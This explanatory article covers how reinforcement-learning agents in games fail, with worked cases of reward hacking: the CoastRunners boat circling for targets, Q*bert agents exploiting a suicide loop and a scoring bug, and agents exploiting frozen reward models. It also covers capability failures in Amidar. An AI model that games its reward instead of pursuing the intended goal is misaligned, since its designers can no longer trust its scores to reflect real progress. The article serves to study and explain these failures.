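# Specification gaming and failures in unseen states in game-playing reinforcement-learning agents

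## How game-playing agents are trained, and three ways they go wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number (the reward) that rates the result, and adjusts itself to get higher rewards more often. Games suit this method because they keep score and a computer can play them millions of times. Programs trained this way now play many video games and board games at or above human level. Yet some of them circle for points instead of finishing a race, or ignore a threat that a beginner would see. Some of this odd behaviour scores well under the reward the designers specified, while the rest appears only in situations that training never included. Telling the two apart requires a rough knowledge of how training works.

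### The loop of state, action and reward

The agent is the program being trained, and the state is the complete situation of the game at one moment. The standard setup for video games comes from DeepMind's *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), which describes an agent that learned from the pixels on the screen. At each time step, the agent received the current picture and picked one joystick action. An emulator, a program that imitates the old games console, then moved the game forward and returned a new picture and a reward, equal to the change in the game score. An agent's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to an action. In modern agents, the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights.

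A reward may arrive thousands of steps after the action that earned it, so it would make little sense to judge each action by the reward that follows at once. Training aims instead at the return, the sum of all rewards from the present step to the end of the game, with later rewards counting for less:

$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}$$

Here $r_{t'}$ is the reward at step $t'$, $T$ is the step at which the game ends, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a point earned 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point, and one earned 1,000 steps from now counts for about 0.00004. A large reward at the end of a long level can therefore count for less than a few small rewards that come sooner.

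*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) points out that researchers commonly train agents on the discounted return but evaluate them on the undiscounted score, because in practice agents score better that way. Mnih and colleagues also replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training, so that one learning method could handle games whose scores differ widely in scale. As a result, the agent could not tell a large reward from a small one. The quantity that training maximizes therefore differs from the game score, and the score is itself only a stand-in for the intended goal, meaning what the designers wanted the agent to achieve.

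### Learning values and learning policies

For each available action $a$ in a state $s$, the deep Q-network (DQN) of Mnih and colleagues estimates $Q(s,a)$, the return that would follow if the agent took that action and played as well as possible afterwards. The agent then picks the action with the highest estimate. Training is based on the Bellman equation, under which the value of an action should equal its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. After each step, the training procedure compares the network's estimate with this target and adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference. The early targets are mostly wrong because they come from the same untrained network, but real rewards gradually correct them. During training, the agent takes some actions at random (every action at first, falling to one step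 in ten after a million frames), so that it tries moves it would not have chosen. It also learns from random samples of its last million frames, not only from the latest one. DQN beat all earlier learning methods on six of the seven games its designers tried, and an expert human player on three. Researchers can also compare the network's prediction of future reward, its value estimate, with the reward the agent goes on to collect.

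Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The best known is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). Its network outputs a probability for each action. The agent plays for a while with the current policy, and PPO then calculates an advantage for each action taken, which is roughly how much better things went than the agent's value estimate had predicted. Actions with a positive advantage become more probable, and those with a negative advantage become less probable. A large change based on a small batch of play can ruin a policy, so PPO removes any incentive to move an action's probability by more than a set proportion, typically 20 per cent, from its value when the agent collected the batch. After several passes over the batch, the agent plays a new one with the updated policy.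 On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that random behaviour scored 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of 0.82 with the limit on probability changes and −0.39 without it.

### Atari as a test bed

Much of the early evidence about such agents comes from games for the Atari 2600, a home console released in 1977. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) built software around an emulator of the console. The software gives an agent the screen and the change in score, and accepts any of 18 joystick actions. They chose Atari because the games are varied and hard enough to interest people, and because outsiders made them, which keeps researchers from designing a test that favors their own method.

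Machine-learning researchers usually train a system on one set of examples and test it on another, but game-playing agents were commonly tested on the same game they had trained on. Bellemare and colleagues tuned their methods on five games and evaluated them on fifty others, carrying over only the method and its settings. On each game, a new agent trained for 5,000 episodes (an episode is one play of the game from start to finish) and was then scored over 500 more episodes of the same game. DQN followed the same pattern. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that one design and one training procedure served for every game, although a network trained for one game could not play another well. Researchers had therefore shown that the learning method was general, but not that any single trained agent was.

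In *ToyBox*, Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018) grant that fitting an agent tightly to its training environment is reasonable if it will only ever run there. Changing the environment was also difficult, because the original Atari programs are black boxes and altering their internals takes laborious reverse engineering. Neither point supports a claim that the agent understands the game. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) list a series of results in which policies from such benchmarks did badly on even slightly adjusted versions of their game.

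An algorithm that Machado and colleagues call the Brute shows how little a high score can prove. Atari games in the original test bed always began in the same state and responded to the same actions in the same way, so the Brute recorded sequences of play and repeated the best one it had found, with an occasional random departure. It averaged 1,432 points in Space Invaders against DQN's 673, and it also won in Asterix, but it lost to DQN in the other three games compared. The experimenters then made the emulator ignore the chosen action a quarter of the time and repeat the previous one. The Brute's score in Space Invaders fell to 148, while DQN's was almost unchanged at 687. DQN had evidently learned something more robust than a fixed sequence of moves, but the disturbance was small and the game itself was the same. Later benchmarks went further by using separate levels for training and testing.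 *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) did this with a platform game named CoinRun.

### A thin slice of the game

In most machine learning, people collect the training data beforehand. A reinforcement-learning agent produces its own data by playing, and how it plays depends on what it has learned so far. Mnih and colleagues give the example of an agent that currently rates moving left as its best action. Samples from the left side of the screen then dominate its training data, and if the agent comes to favor moving right, samples from the right side dominate instead. DQN reduces this effect, but doesn't eliminate it, by also training on stored samples of earlier play. As the agent improves, it spends more of its time on routes that already work.

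Those routes are a tiny part of what the game allows. Bellemare and colleagues calculate that 18 actions at 60 frames a second give about $10^{75}$ possible action sequences for a single second of play. Many of these lead to the same state, but DQN trained on only ten million frames, and no conceivable amount of training would cover more than a small fraction of the rest. The training distribution is the set of states, levels and opponents that the agent met in training, along with how often it met each. It covers a narrow range of situations, close to those that the agent's usual play leads to.

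A game's states can be divided into three groups according to how a trained agent plays. The first contains the states the agent visits when it plays normally. The second contains states it could reach with different moves but does not, such as a corner of the maze that its usual route leaves out. The third contains unreachable states, which are valid but cannot be produced by any sequence of play from the normal start, so a researcher has to edit the game to set them up. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, a wall missing only one brick from its middle is unreachable because the ball would have to break other bricks to get there. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) uses these groups to formally define generalisation, and classes good play in the agent's usual states as the weakest kind.

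Narrow experience leaves gaps, and it can also make an irrelevant detail look like the reason for an action. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a small cross-shaped game in which a character must reach the centre. The game has four training versions, each with its own starting point and background colour. An agent that has stopped exploring sees only the best route in each version, and along those routes the colour predicts the right move perfectly. The agent could therefore learn to read the colour and ignore where the character stands. The colour would then be a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in training but is not the reason the action is right. If the agent trains on every state it could reach, each colour appears with several different right moves and the correlation disappears.

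Wider experience seems to help agents somewhat. In a second game, Weltevrede and colleagues mixed random moves into the memory of a DQN agent. Its results on the training versions hardly changed and its results on new versions improved slightly, but its value estimates became less accurate, which ought to work against generalisation.

Agents do not fail in every unfamiliar state. Foley and colleagues built an editable version of Breakout and tested two PPO agents on it. Both coped surprisingly well when the ball started at angles they may never have seen in training, though results varied considerably between trials. They did much worse when only one brick blocked a tunnel through the wall. Breaking that brick would have led to a high reward, but the agents sent the ball to the same places regardless of the wall's layout. One agent favoured the right side, and the other, which had five times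 as much training, favoured the centre column.

### Three kinds of failure

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, means scoring highly on the reward as written while missing the intended goal. It can happen even in familiar situations. In the Atari version of Tennis, Bellemare and colleagues found that a policy of doing nothing outscored their learning agents because it never lost a point. Machado and colleagues warn that in some games an agent can maximise its score by collecting small rewards in a loop, without pursuing what a human player would consider the point of the game.

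In a capability failure, the agent behaves incompetently in an unseen state and pursues no goal. Its skill does not carry over, so it dithers or repeats a useless habit.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes goal misgeneralisation as a failure in which a policy keeps its capabilities in new situations but behaves as if it were pursuing a proxy goal, one that called for much the same behaviour as the true goal in most of training. The paper traces the contrast with capability failure to the researcher Paul Christiano, who in 2018 called incompetent failures benign and competent ones malign. It explains that the wrong goal can survive training mostly because the two goals rarely call for different behaviour. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and the goals call for different behaviour in one training level out of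 a thousand. An agent that always follows the proxy then loses at most 0.001 on average, and no real training run is exact enough to guarantee removing so small a loss.

Three questions separate these failures in most cases.

| | Did training cover the state? | Does the written reward rate the behaviour highly? | Is the behaviour skilled towards some end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Usually yes | Yes | Yes |
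| Capability failure | No | No | No |
| Goal misgeneralisation | No, or very rarely | No | Yes |

The answers are not always clear. Coverage is a matter of degree, as the example of one level in a thousand suggests. An observer has to judge from outside whether behaviour is skilled towards some end, and a persistent habit can look a lot like a purpose. The middle column is the easiest to fill in, because the reward is written down and anyone can apply it to what the agent did.

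An agent's behaviour alone does not show why it failed. For example, in a hypothetical platform game, an agent has to move a character across a ledge and through a door, but it walks the character off the edge.

Suppose that three gems worth 10 points each lie near the start, and that leaving by the door earns 50 points and ends the game. Falling loses no points and returns the character to the start with the gems restored. If there is time for ten rounds, collecting the gems and falling each time earns 300 points, while collecting them once and leaving by the door earns 80. The agent has fallen thousands of times in training, and falling earns more reward than leaving. This is specification gaming, and the remedy is to rewrite the reward.

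Now suppose a fall loses the agent 100 points and ends the game. The agent learns to cross safely. A tester then places a harmless crate on the ledge, which never happened in training, and the character shuffles back and forth beside the crate until the character falls off. This behavior earns a low reward and the shuffling achieves nothing, so it counts as a capability failure.

Suppose instead that the same penalty applies, but a red lamp hung over the door in every training level. The tester leaves the door where it was and hangs the lamp in the air beyond the edge. The character dodges two enemies, clears a gap with a well-timed jump, and runs off the edge towards the lamp. This looks like goal misgeneralisation, with the lamp as the shortcut, but a single fall is weak evidence, so the tester can try hanging the lamp in other places. If the character gets past the obstacles and reaches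 the lamp each time, the agent has kept its skill and is using it to reach the lamp. That explanation is wrong if the character falls off the same edge wherever the lamp hangs.

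## CoastRunners and Q*bert: collecting points instead of playing the game

Real agents have behaved like the hypothetical character that kept falling off a ledge to collect the same gems again. The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, which describes an agent that trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners and learned to drive in circles.

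### The boat in the lagoon

Most people who play CoastRunners try to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game does not directly reward progress round the course. Players score by hitting targets along the route. Someone who races normally hits targets on the way, so OpenAI reasonably assumed that a high score would go with a good race. It used the score as the reward and included the game in an internal benchmark of how well agents race.

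The agent found an isolated lagoon where the boat could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, and it timed the circle so that the boat reached them just as they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. The agent still scored 20 per cent more on average than human players, and more than anyone can score by completing the course normally. Clark and Amodei give no raw scores and don't say how many games they averaged, so the 20 per cent figure is only a rough description of one agent's performance.

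If circling really does score higher than any normal race, the agent had no better strategy to find on the course. It had learned behavior that the reward favored, in water it had crossed many times during training, and further training would probably have made the circling more efficient. A benchmark that recorded only the score would have listed the agent as a better racer than a human, and somebody had to watch the boat to notice that it was not racing.

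Would a bonus for finishing have helped? Some invented numbers show that it might not. Suppose the agent can either collect 3 points every 20 steps in the lagoon for as long as it likes, or complete the course and receive 50 points after 200 steps, when the game ends. With a discount factor of 0.99, the lagoon is worth

$$3\gamma^{20} + 3\gamma^{40} + 3\gamma^{60} + \dots = \frac{3\gamma^{20}}{1-\gamma^{20}} \approx 13.5$$

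and the finish is worth $50\gamma^{200} \approx 6.7$. Circling is worth twice as much, and the bonus would have to exceed about 100 points before finishing paid better.

With these rewards, no discount factor between 0 and 1 makes finishing the better choice. The discounting shrinks the distant bonus to less than a seventh of its size, but weakening it doesn't change the result. Raising the discount factor to 0.999 makes the finish worth about 41 and the lagoon about 148, because all the later laps also count for more. Without discounting, the total reward from circling exceeds the bonus after 340 steps.

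DeepMind (2020) uses the same boat to illustrate a danger in reward shaping, the practice of adding small rewards along the way to make a distant goal easier to learn. These rewards can change which policy is best unless they are potential-based. In potential-based shaping, a designer gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, such as the fraction of the course already covered, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for a move from $s$ to $s'$. The boat then gains reward by moving forward and loses it by moving backwards, so it gains nothing from a full circle, whereas the targets in the lagoon gave reward again on every lap.

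DeepMind's account suggests that someone added the target rewards to help the agent learn, a practice called reward shaping. Clark and Amodei describe a simpler mistake, in which OpenAI trained the agent on the game's own score, which awarded points for hitting targets. The difference affects the remedy, because a designer can remove a bad shaping reward and train on the original one. In CoastRunners the target points were the original reward, so someone would have had to write a new one.

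### Training by total score

The other famous case comes from Q\*bert, an Atari game in which the player hops a character around a pyramid of cubes. Each cube changes colour when the character lands on it, and the level ends once they have all changed. Enemies chase the character, and it can also fall off the edge. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents on Q\*bert and seven other Atari games with an evolution strategy, a method from the 1970s that works quite differently from DQN or PPO.

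An evolution strategy treats the policy network as a long list of numbers, in this case about 1.7 million weights. In each round, the program makes 798 copies of the current list, adds small random changes to each, and lets every copy play one game. It then ranks the copies by total score, keeps the best 50, and moves the original list towards a weighted average of them:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \sigma \sum_{j=1}^{50} w_j\,\epsilon_j$$

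Here $\theta_t$ is the current list of weights, $\epsilon_j$ is the random change in the copy ranked $j$-th, $\sigma$ sets the size of the changes, and $w_j$ is the copy's weight in the average, which is smaller for lower-ranked copies. The top copy supplies about 8 per cent of the average however large its lead, so a trick has to work for many copies before it dominates the search.

DQN and PPO use the rewards at individual steps to calculate gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would affect the result. The evolution strategy uses only the total score at the end of the game and doesn't identify which of several thousand moves earned the points. Chrabaszcz and colleagues present it as an alternative to the usual reinforcement-learning algorithms for the same task. The agent found the exploits in Q\*bert through this search for a high total score. Because the method has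 no value estimate or discount factor, the exploits can't be a side effect of bad value estimates or discounting.

The choice of when to end an episode mattered more. Chrabaszcz and colleagues let each episode last through all of the character's lives because they wanted to allow strategies that span several lives. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) point out in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* that DQN and some of its successors ended a training episode at the first death. An agent trained that way gets no reward after a death, so it has a strong reason to stay alive. The Q\*bert agents could keep playing after losing a life and learn from what followed.

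### Two exploits in Q\*bert

One agent collected some points at the start of the game and then stopped working on the level. It let an enemy, a purple spring, come right next to its character, then jumped off the pyramid. The enemy followed and died, which earned points. The character came back, another enemy approached, and the agent repeated the cycle over and over.

Two papers give different reasons why the deaths did not end the game. According to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, the agent lost a life with each jump, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra one. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand anecdotes about evolutionary algorithms, attributes it to a known bug that stops the game from counting the jump as a lost life. Chrabaszcz and Hutter co-wrote both papers, so the later explanation may be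 a correction, but Lehman and colleagues do not call it one.

If the first account is right, the agent exploited an ordinary rule of the game, and the cycle would break down if kills earned far fewer points. If the second is right, it exploited a programming error, and the character could go on dying no matter how few points a kill earned. A count of the lives would settle the question, but nobody reports one. The behaviour is specification gaming in either case, since the agent raised its score without finishing the level.

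In the other exploit, the agent completed the first level and then made the character jump from cube to cube, apparently at random. The game did not move on to the second level, for a reason that Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not identify. Instead, the cubes began to blink and the agent gained points very quickly, reaching nearly a million before the time limit. According to Lehman and colleagues, the highest published score until then was about 24,000, and the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know of the bug.

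Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained three networks with their simple strategy and three with their own copy of a more specialised one from OpenAI, then tested each network in 30 games. The table gives the mean Q\*bert score and its spread for each training run, ordered from best to worst within each row.

| Method and training time | Best run | Middle run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's strategy, 1 hour | 8,275 ± 0 | 1,400 ± 0 | 1,250 ± 0 |
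| Simple strategy, 1 hour | 8,000 ± 0 | 6,625 ± 0 | 5,850 ± 0 |
| OpenAI's strategy, 5 hours | 12,775 ± 0 | 5,075 ± 0 | 4,300 ± 0 |
| Simple strategy, 5 hours | 263,242 ± 433,050 | 16,673.3 ± 6.2 | 5,136.7 ± 4,093.9 |

The best run has a spread larger than its mean because the agent usually missed the bug. It scored low in 22 of its 30 test games, even though its weights were the same in every game. Eight games at around 970,000 points and 22 at around 6,500 would give almost exactly the mean and spread in the table. If that is roughly what happened, no game had a score close to the average of 263,242.

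The test games differed only in their opening, where the character stood still for up to 30 steps. This small change often prevented the agent from triggering the exploit, which seems to depend on completing the first level in a particular order. In this respect the agent resembles the Brute, the program that repeated recorded moves. An agent can score very highly by gaming the reward under certain conditions and still be fragile when those conditions change slightly.

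The middle run's scores hardly varied from game to game. That would fit a fixed routine such as the repeated suicide, although Chrabaszcz and colleagues do not say which run learned it. After one hour of training, no run had scored above 8,275. The million-point games came with longer training and in only one run of three, so a researcher who stopped early could easily have missed the bug.

The figure of nearly a million also depends on the time limit of 25,000 steps. Lehman and colleagues think the agent could have kept collecting points indefinitely. An endless loop has no natural final score, so comparing two agents that have each found one mostly measures how long the experimenters let them play. Toromanoff and colleagues make a similar complaint about easy games such as Atlantis, where agents never die and the score grows roughly in proportion to the time allowed.

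### Loops that pay and loops that don't

Agents also raise their scores by dying in Road Runner, where the player controls a bird that runs from a coyote and scores by eating seed and knocking the coyote out. *Trial without Error* (2017) reports that agents learn to get the bird killed at a precise moment on level 1, which sends it back to repeat part of that level. They score more there than on level 2, which takes a long time to master. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017) also reports that agents typically reach superhuman scores in Road Runner through an exploit that looks nothing like human play.

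*Trial without Error* describes the Road Runner exploit as a local optimum, meaning that no small change to the policy improves its score, though a very different policy might score higher. An agent that went on to level 2 would lose points at first and might regain them only after long practice. Road Runner is therefore a less clear-cut case than CoastRunners, where circling scored higher than racing normally. The exploit still earns more of the written reward than human players do.

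Agents can also get stuck in loops that earn little reward. Toromanoff and colleagues trained improved versions of DQN and found that some agents discovered a small, steady source of reward early and kept exploiting it for the rest of training. In Bank Heist, bonuses reappear when the player changes level, and the agent scored poorly because it took the same bonus repeatedly until time ran out. Similar loops occurred in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham. These agents failed because they had not explored enough to find other ways of playing that would have earned far more, whereas the CoastRunners agent failed because its reward was flawed.

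Circling can even lower the score. *"Superstition" in the Network* (Bontrager, Khalifa et al., 2019) describes small games built to mislead agents. In one of them, Flower, seeds are worth nothing when they sprout and up to 10 points once they have grown. The agents learned a circuit through all the flowers, and their scores improved. As the agents got faster, the flowers no longer had time to grow, and the scores fell. The trained agents averaged about 229 points, while a planning program that could simulate its moves averaged 605. Unlike the boat's lap of the lagoon, which might look similar on video but earned more than the alternative, the circuit in Flower earned less and so is not an example of specification gaming.

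Applying this test requires knowing which reward the agent trained on. In Bowling, ten strikes in a row bring a single reward of 300 points. Most Atari agents, like DQN, train on rewards clipped to 1 or −1, so a perfect game earns them no more than one pin. Toromanoff and colleagues found that their agent avoided strikes and spares and knocked the pins down a few at a time, which produces many small rewards. This lowered its game score but worked well for the clipped reward. The researchers, rather than the game's makers, created this mismatch by clipping the rewards.

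Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained agents on the raw score, without clipping, and the agents pursued large rewards, sometimes at the expense of the main objective. In Space Invaders, the best agent hit the valuable mother ship every time it crossed the screen. In Alien, the agent picked up an item that makes the character invincible and waited where new enemies appear, collecting points for each one. It did not detect when the invincibility ran out.

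These examples don't show how common specification gaming is. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions because they were surprising, and researchers who saw nothing odd had little to submit.

### When the score counter fails

A fault can also corrupt the reward without any exploit by the agent. Toromanoff and colleagues trained agents on 61 Atari games and found that in Asterix, Video Pinball and Defender, the emulator gives a reward of minus one million when the score reaches one million, which resets the agent's total to zero. In Asterix, the recorded scores rose to a million and then jumped between zero and a million, so the agent seemed to have forgotten how to play when it was playing almost perfectly. A weaker agent that never reached a million could appear to be better. Toromanoff and colleagues see the same pattern in scores published in two earlier papers.

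Clipping probably protected the training by changing a reward of minus one million to minus one. An agent trained on the raw score would have had good reason to stop just short of a million, and an observer might have mistaken this for an odd preference. The counter in Q\*bert also returns to zero after 99,999, but the totals near a million show that the software did not count this as a loss of points.

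In two other games, the emulator could get stuck, which an observer might have mistaken for a failure by the agent. With no time limit, BattleZone regularly reached a point where more than 20 hours of random actions neither earned a reward nor ended the game, and Yar's Revenge sometimes did the same. Toromanoff and colleagues recommend ending any game after five minutes without a reward. They also suggest ignoring any reward below minus 1,000, because no genuine reward in the 61 games is that low.

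### Demonstrations and human feedback

Clark and Amodei suggested three ways to prevent failures like the one in CoastRunners, besides writing rewards more carefully. An agent could learn by imitating people, nearly all of whom would try to finish the race. People could also judge the agent's attempts, and a very small amount of this feedback might have been enough to stop the boat from circling. Or an agent could train on many similar games and infer from them that the goal of a race is usually to finish.

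They conceded that all these methods might have shortcomings, but they mainly described problems with inferring the reward from other games. An agent that has played many racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might wrongly infer that leaving the road is never serious. If a neural network infers the reward, it may also assign high values to strange situations that match no sensible goal.

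An agent that only copies people can't do much better than they do, and in most Atari games it does considerably worse. Researchers therefore tend to combine demonstrations with a reward, which leaves the agent free to depart from the demonstrations. *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* (2019) describes agents trained this way on eight tasks. In one task, the agents found a bug in the environment and used it to get superhuman scores, a strategy that none of the demonstrations contained.

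Human feedback received a more thorough test from Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Amodei was one of the authors. They trained agents on nine Atari games without giving them the score, and even blacked it out on the screen. An agent first learned to imitate an expert player. An annotator then watched pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long, and chose the one closer to the goal. From these choices a second neural network, the reward model, learned to predict how much reward each picture deserved. It did so by treating the choice between clips $A$ and $B$ as a matter of probability:

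$$\hat{P}[A \succ B] = \frac{e^{\hat{r}(A)}}{e^{\hat{r}(A)} + e^{\hat{r}(B)}}$$

Here $\hat{r}(A)$ is the predicted reward added up over clip $A$. If that total is one point higher than the total for clip $B$, the formula gives a 73 per cent chance that the annotator prefers $A$. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the annotator's choices. Meanwhile, the agent trained on the predicted reward and produced new clips for the annotator to judge, up to 6,800 pairs in all. Agents trained this way did better than pure imitation in at least seven of the nine games and better than human players in Pong and Enduro.

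Ibarz and colleagues then looked for specification gaming by freezing reward models from successful runs and training agents from scratch on the frozen models' predictions. This brought no significant improvement in any game, although a fixed reward model should be easier to learn from than one that is still changing. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse. Their predicted reward climbed steeply while the true score collapsed, because they had found behaviour that the reward model wrongly rated highly.

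Like the agent, the reward model was trained on a limited set of situations. It had learned from clips of one agent's play, and a new agent could reach situations that no annotator had judged, where the predicted reward may be far too high. An agent trained to maximize predicted reward will tend to end up there. This would explain why continued feedback helped. When the annotator kept judging new clips, the exploit soon appeared in them and received low ratings, which corrected the reward model. Ibarz and colleagues saw scores dip temporarily while feedback continued, especially when some labels were wrong, but they found lasting exploitation only with frozen reward models. Reward models of the same kind later became a standard part of training language models, which can also learn to exploit them.

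The experiment only partly supports Clark and Amodei's suggestion. They hoped that very little feedback would be enough, but here someone had to keep watching for as long as the agent was learning. In most of the runs, the annotator was a program that chose between clips according to the game score. This is a good test of whether a reward model can learn an annotator's preferences, but it can't show whether feedback corrects a bad score, because such a program would have counted every lap the boat made in the lagoon as good.

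With real people as annotators, the results were similar in most games, better in Beamrider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The annotators tended to favour clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. They meant this to help, but it created what Ibarz and colleagues call reward pits, where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator also penalised deaths, which the Atari score does not. Ibarz and colleagues counted this as a mismatch because they treated the score as the true goal. In Q\*bert, an annotator who also disliked deaths would have marked down the suicides that the score rewarded.

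## Amidar: standing still after one line is filled in

The agents that exploited CoastRunners and Q\*bert collected plenty of reward without pursuing the aim of the game. An agent trained on the Atari game Amidar had a reward that matched the game's aim, and it played well from the normal start. But when Witty and colleagues filled in one line on the board before play began, it collected about a tenth of its usual reward. The test was part of a study of how agents cope with states they do not normally visit.

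### The game and an editable copy

Amidar resembles Pac-Man. The player moves along the lines of a grid and earns points for covering each line segment for the first time. Five enemies patrol the same grid, and touching one ends the episode. The aim is to fill in all 88 segments.

Amidar, like the other games in the original Atari test bed, has no randomness. Witty and colleagues wrote a close copy called Intervenidar, which lets a researcher change the board, the enemies or the player's position at any moment. The enemies in Intervenidar normally follow a fixed schedule that sets their positions at every step, whatever the player does.

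The agent was a DQN with three later improvements, including double Q-learning, which helps keep value estimates from drifting too high. It received the current frame and the previous three in greyscale, and chose among five movement actions. Its reward was 1 whenever the score rose and 0 otherwise. Death therefore carried no direct penalty, but it ended the chance to earn more reward.

### Generalisation by type of state

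For a state $s$, let $\hat{v}(s)$ be the agent's value estimate, $v_\pi(s)$ the return it actually gets on average by following its policy $\pi$ from there, and $v^*(s)$ the return that the best possible policy would get. Witty and colleagues require two gaps to be small:

$$|\hat{v}(s) - v_\pi(s)| < \delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad v^*(s) - v_\pi(s) < \beta$$

Here $\delta$ and $\beta$ are small positive numbers. The first condition means the agent predicts its own results accurately, and the second means those results are close to the best available. An agent that stood still and correctly expected to earn nothing would meet only the first condition.

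An agent has high *repetition* performance if both conditions hold in every state it visits in normal play. *Interpolation* covers states the agent could reach but does not, and *extrapolation* covers unreachable states. Both are stricter than repetition because the conditions must hold for every available action, including those the agent would not choose.

To explain why they test agents in states that the game can never produce, Witty and colleagues describe an agent that uses a table with one entry for each state and action instead of a neural network. Given enough exploration, it could visit every reachable state and fill in the whole table correctly. It would then pass the tests of repetition and interpolation, but few people would say that it generalises, because it only looks up stored entries. Unreachable states also help an outside evaluator who has no record of the training, because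 the agent cannot have met them before.

Nobody can check every state of Amidar or calculate the best possible return from each, so the experiments used two simpler measures. Total accumulated reward is the sum of the rewards from the test state to the end of the episode. Value estimate error is $\hat{v}(s) - v_\pi(s)$, which is positive when the agent overestimates its return. The second measure is useful because a low total may only mean that the agent started in a state where it could not score, such as one where enemies have the player cornered. A good agent's value estimate for that state should be zero.

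### How the researchers made the test states

Witty and colleagues produced reachable but unfamiliar states in three ways. They handed control to the agent after 100, 200 and so on up to 900 steps of play. For human starts, four people played 30 games each, and the researchers took nine states from each of 75 long games. For agent swaps, a differently trained agent played the opening. In the third method, the agent played its own opening and then took 10 or 20 random actions.

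The unreachable states came from five edits, all made before play began:

- removing between one and four enemies
- moving one enemy 1 to 20 steps along its path
- adding one vertical line segment at a random place
- filling in between one and four segments that do not touch each other
- starting the player at a random free spot, a little away from any enemy

These edits changed the game itself, in ways a person would understand at a glance. They were not designed to fool the network, unlike the tiny pixel patterns that researchers can often find to make an image classifier fail.

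### An agent that stays where it is

The agent did worst when the researchers filled in lines or moved the player. In those games it mostly stayed still, and many episodes ended before it had covered a single segment. Episodes were shorter and value errors were larger after the edits than in the reachable test states.

Filling in a line makes Amidar slightly easier, if anything, because it leaves the agent one segment closer to finishing the level. The enemies move on a fixed schedule, so a program that ignored the screen and replayed the agent's usual moves would have lost at most the points for the filled segment. The Brute, which beat DQN at Space Invaders by repeating recorded moves, would have lost hardly any points on this test. The agent failed because it responded to the screen, and the change there disrupted its choice of action.

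Standing still earns nothing under the written reward, which rules out specification gaming. It also does not protect the player from the enemies and has no other apparent purpose, so it looks like a capability failure.

An agent that plays nearly the same game every time can easily learn shortcuts. At any given point on its usual route, the player, the enemies and the filled lines are always in the same places, and the network can base its choice on any of them. *Bad Habits* (2023) calls this policy confounding. The policy influences what the agent observes, which creates correlations that hold only while the agent keeps to its usual path. *Breaking Habits* (2025) distinguishes the resulting failures from those caused by changes to the environment's rewards, appearance or rules, because the environment stays the same and only the agent's path through it differs. Human starts and agent swaps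 test for these failures directly.

### Why the agent expected too much

From the normal start, the agent's value estimates were slightly too high about as often as they were slightly too low. In the unfamiliar states, they were consistently too high, whether or not those states were reachable.

Part of the reason is that DQN takes the action with the highest estimated value, which favours actions whose estimates happen to be too high. If five actions are equally good and the network's errors on them are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and a standard deviation of one point, the highest estimate will be about 1.16 points too high on average. This does little harm in familiar states, because when the agent tries an overrated action, it scores less than estimated and training lowers the estimate.

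A small error of this kind could keep the player still. Suppose heading for an uncovered line is worth 15. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting one step and then playing well is worth 0.99 × 15 = 14.85, so waiting is only slightly worse. If the network wrongly estimates the value of waiting as 15.05, the agent waits.

During training, it would soon learn better. Waiting brings no reward, and the next state looks much the same, with a best action that again seems to be worth 15.05. The training target for waiting is therefore

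$$0 + 0.99 \times 15.05 \approx 14.90$$

Once the estimate falls to this target, waiting ranks below moving and the agent sets off.

That correction doesn't happen in an edited game, because the network did not train on the state and no longer learns during the test. The agent waits, the screen barely changes, and the same error leads it to wait again. Each estimate is based on the agent playing well from the next step onward, but the agent keeps waiting. Its estimate stays at about 15 points until an enemy arrives, though it collects no points in that time.

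Real agents do rank actions by margins this small. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) found that in Seaquest, the gap between the estimated values of the best and second-best actions averaged about 0.04, while the states had values of about 15. Witty and colleagues do not report estimates for single actions in Amidar, so this explanation of the waiting is plausible but untested.

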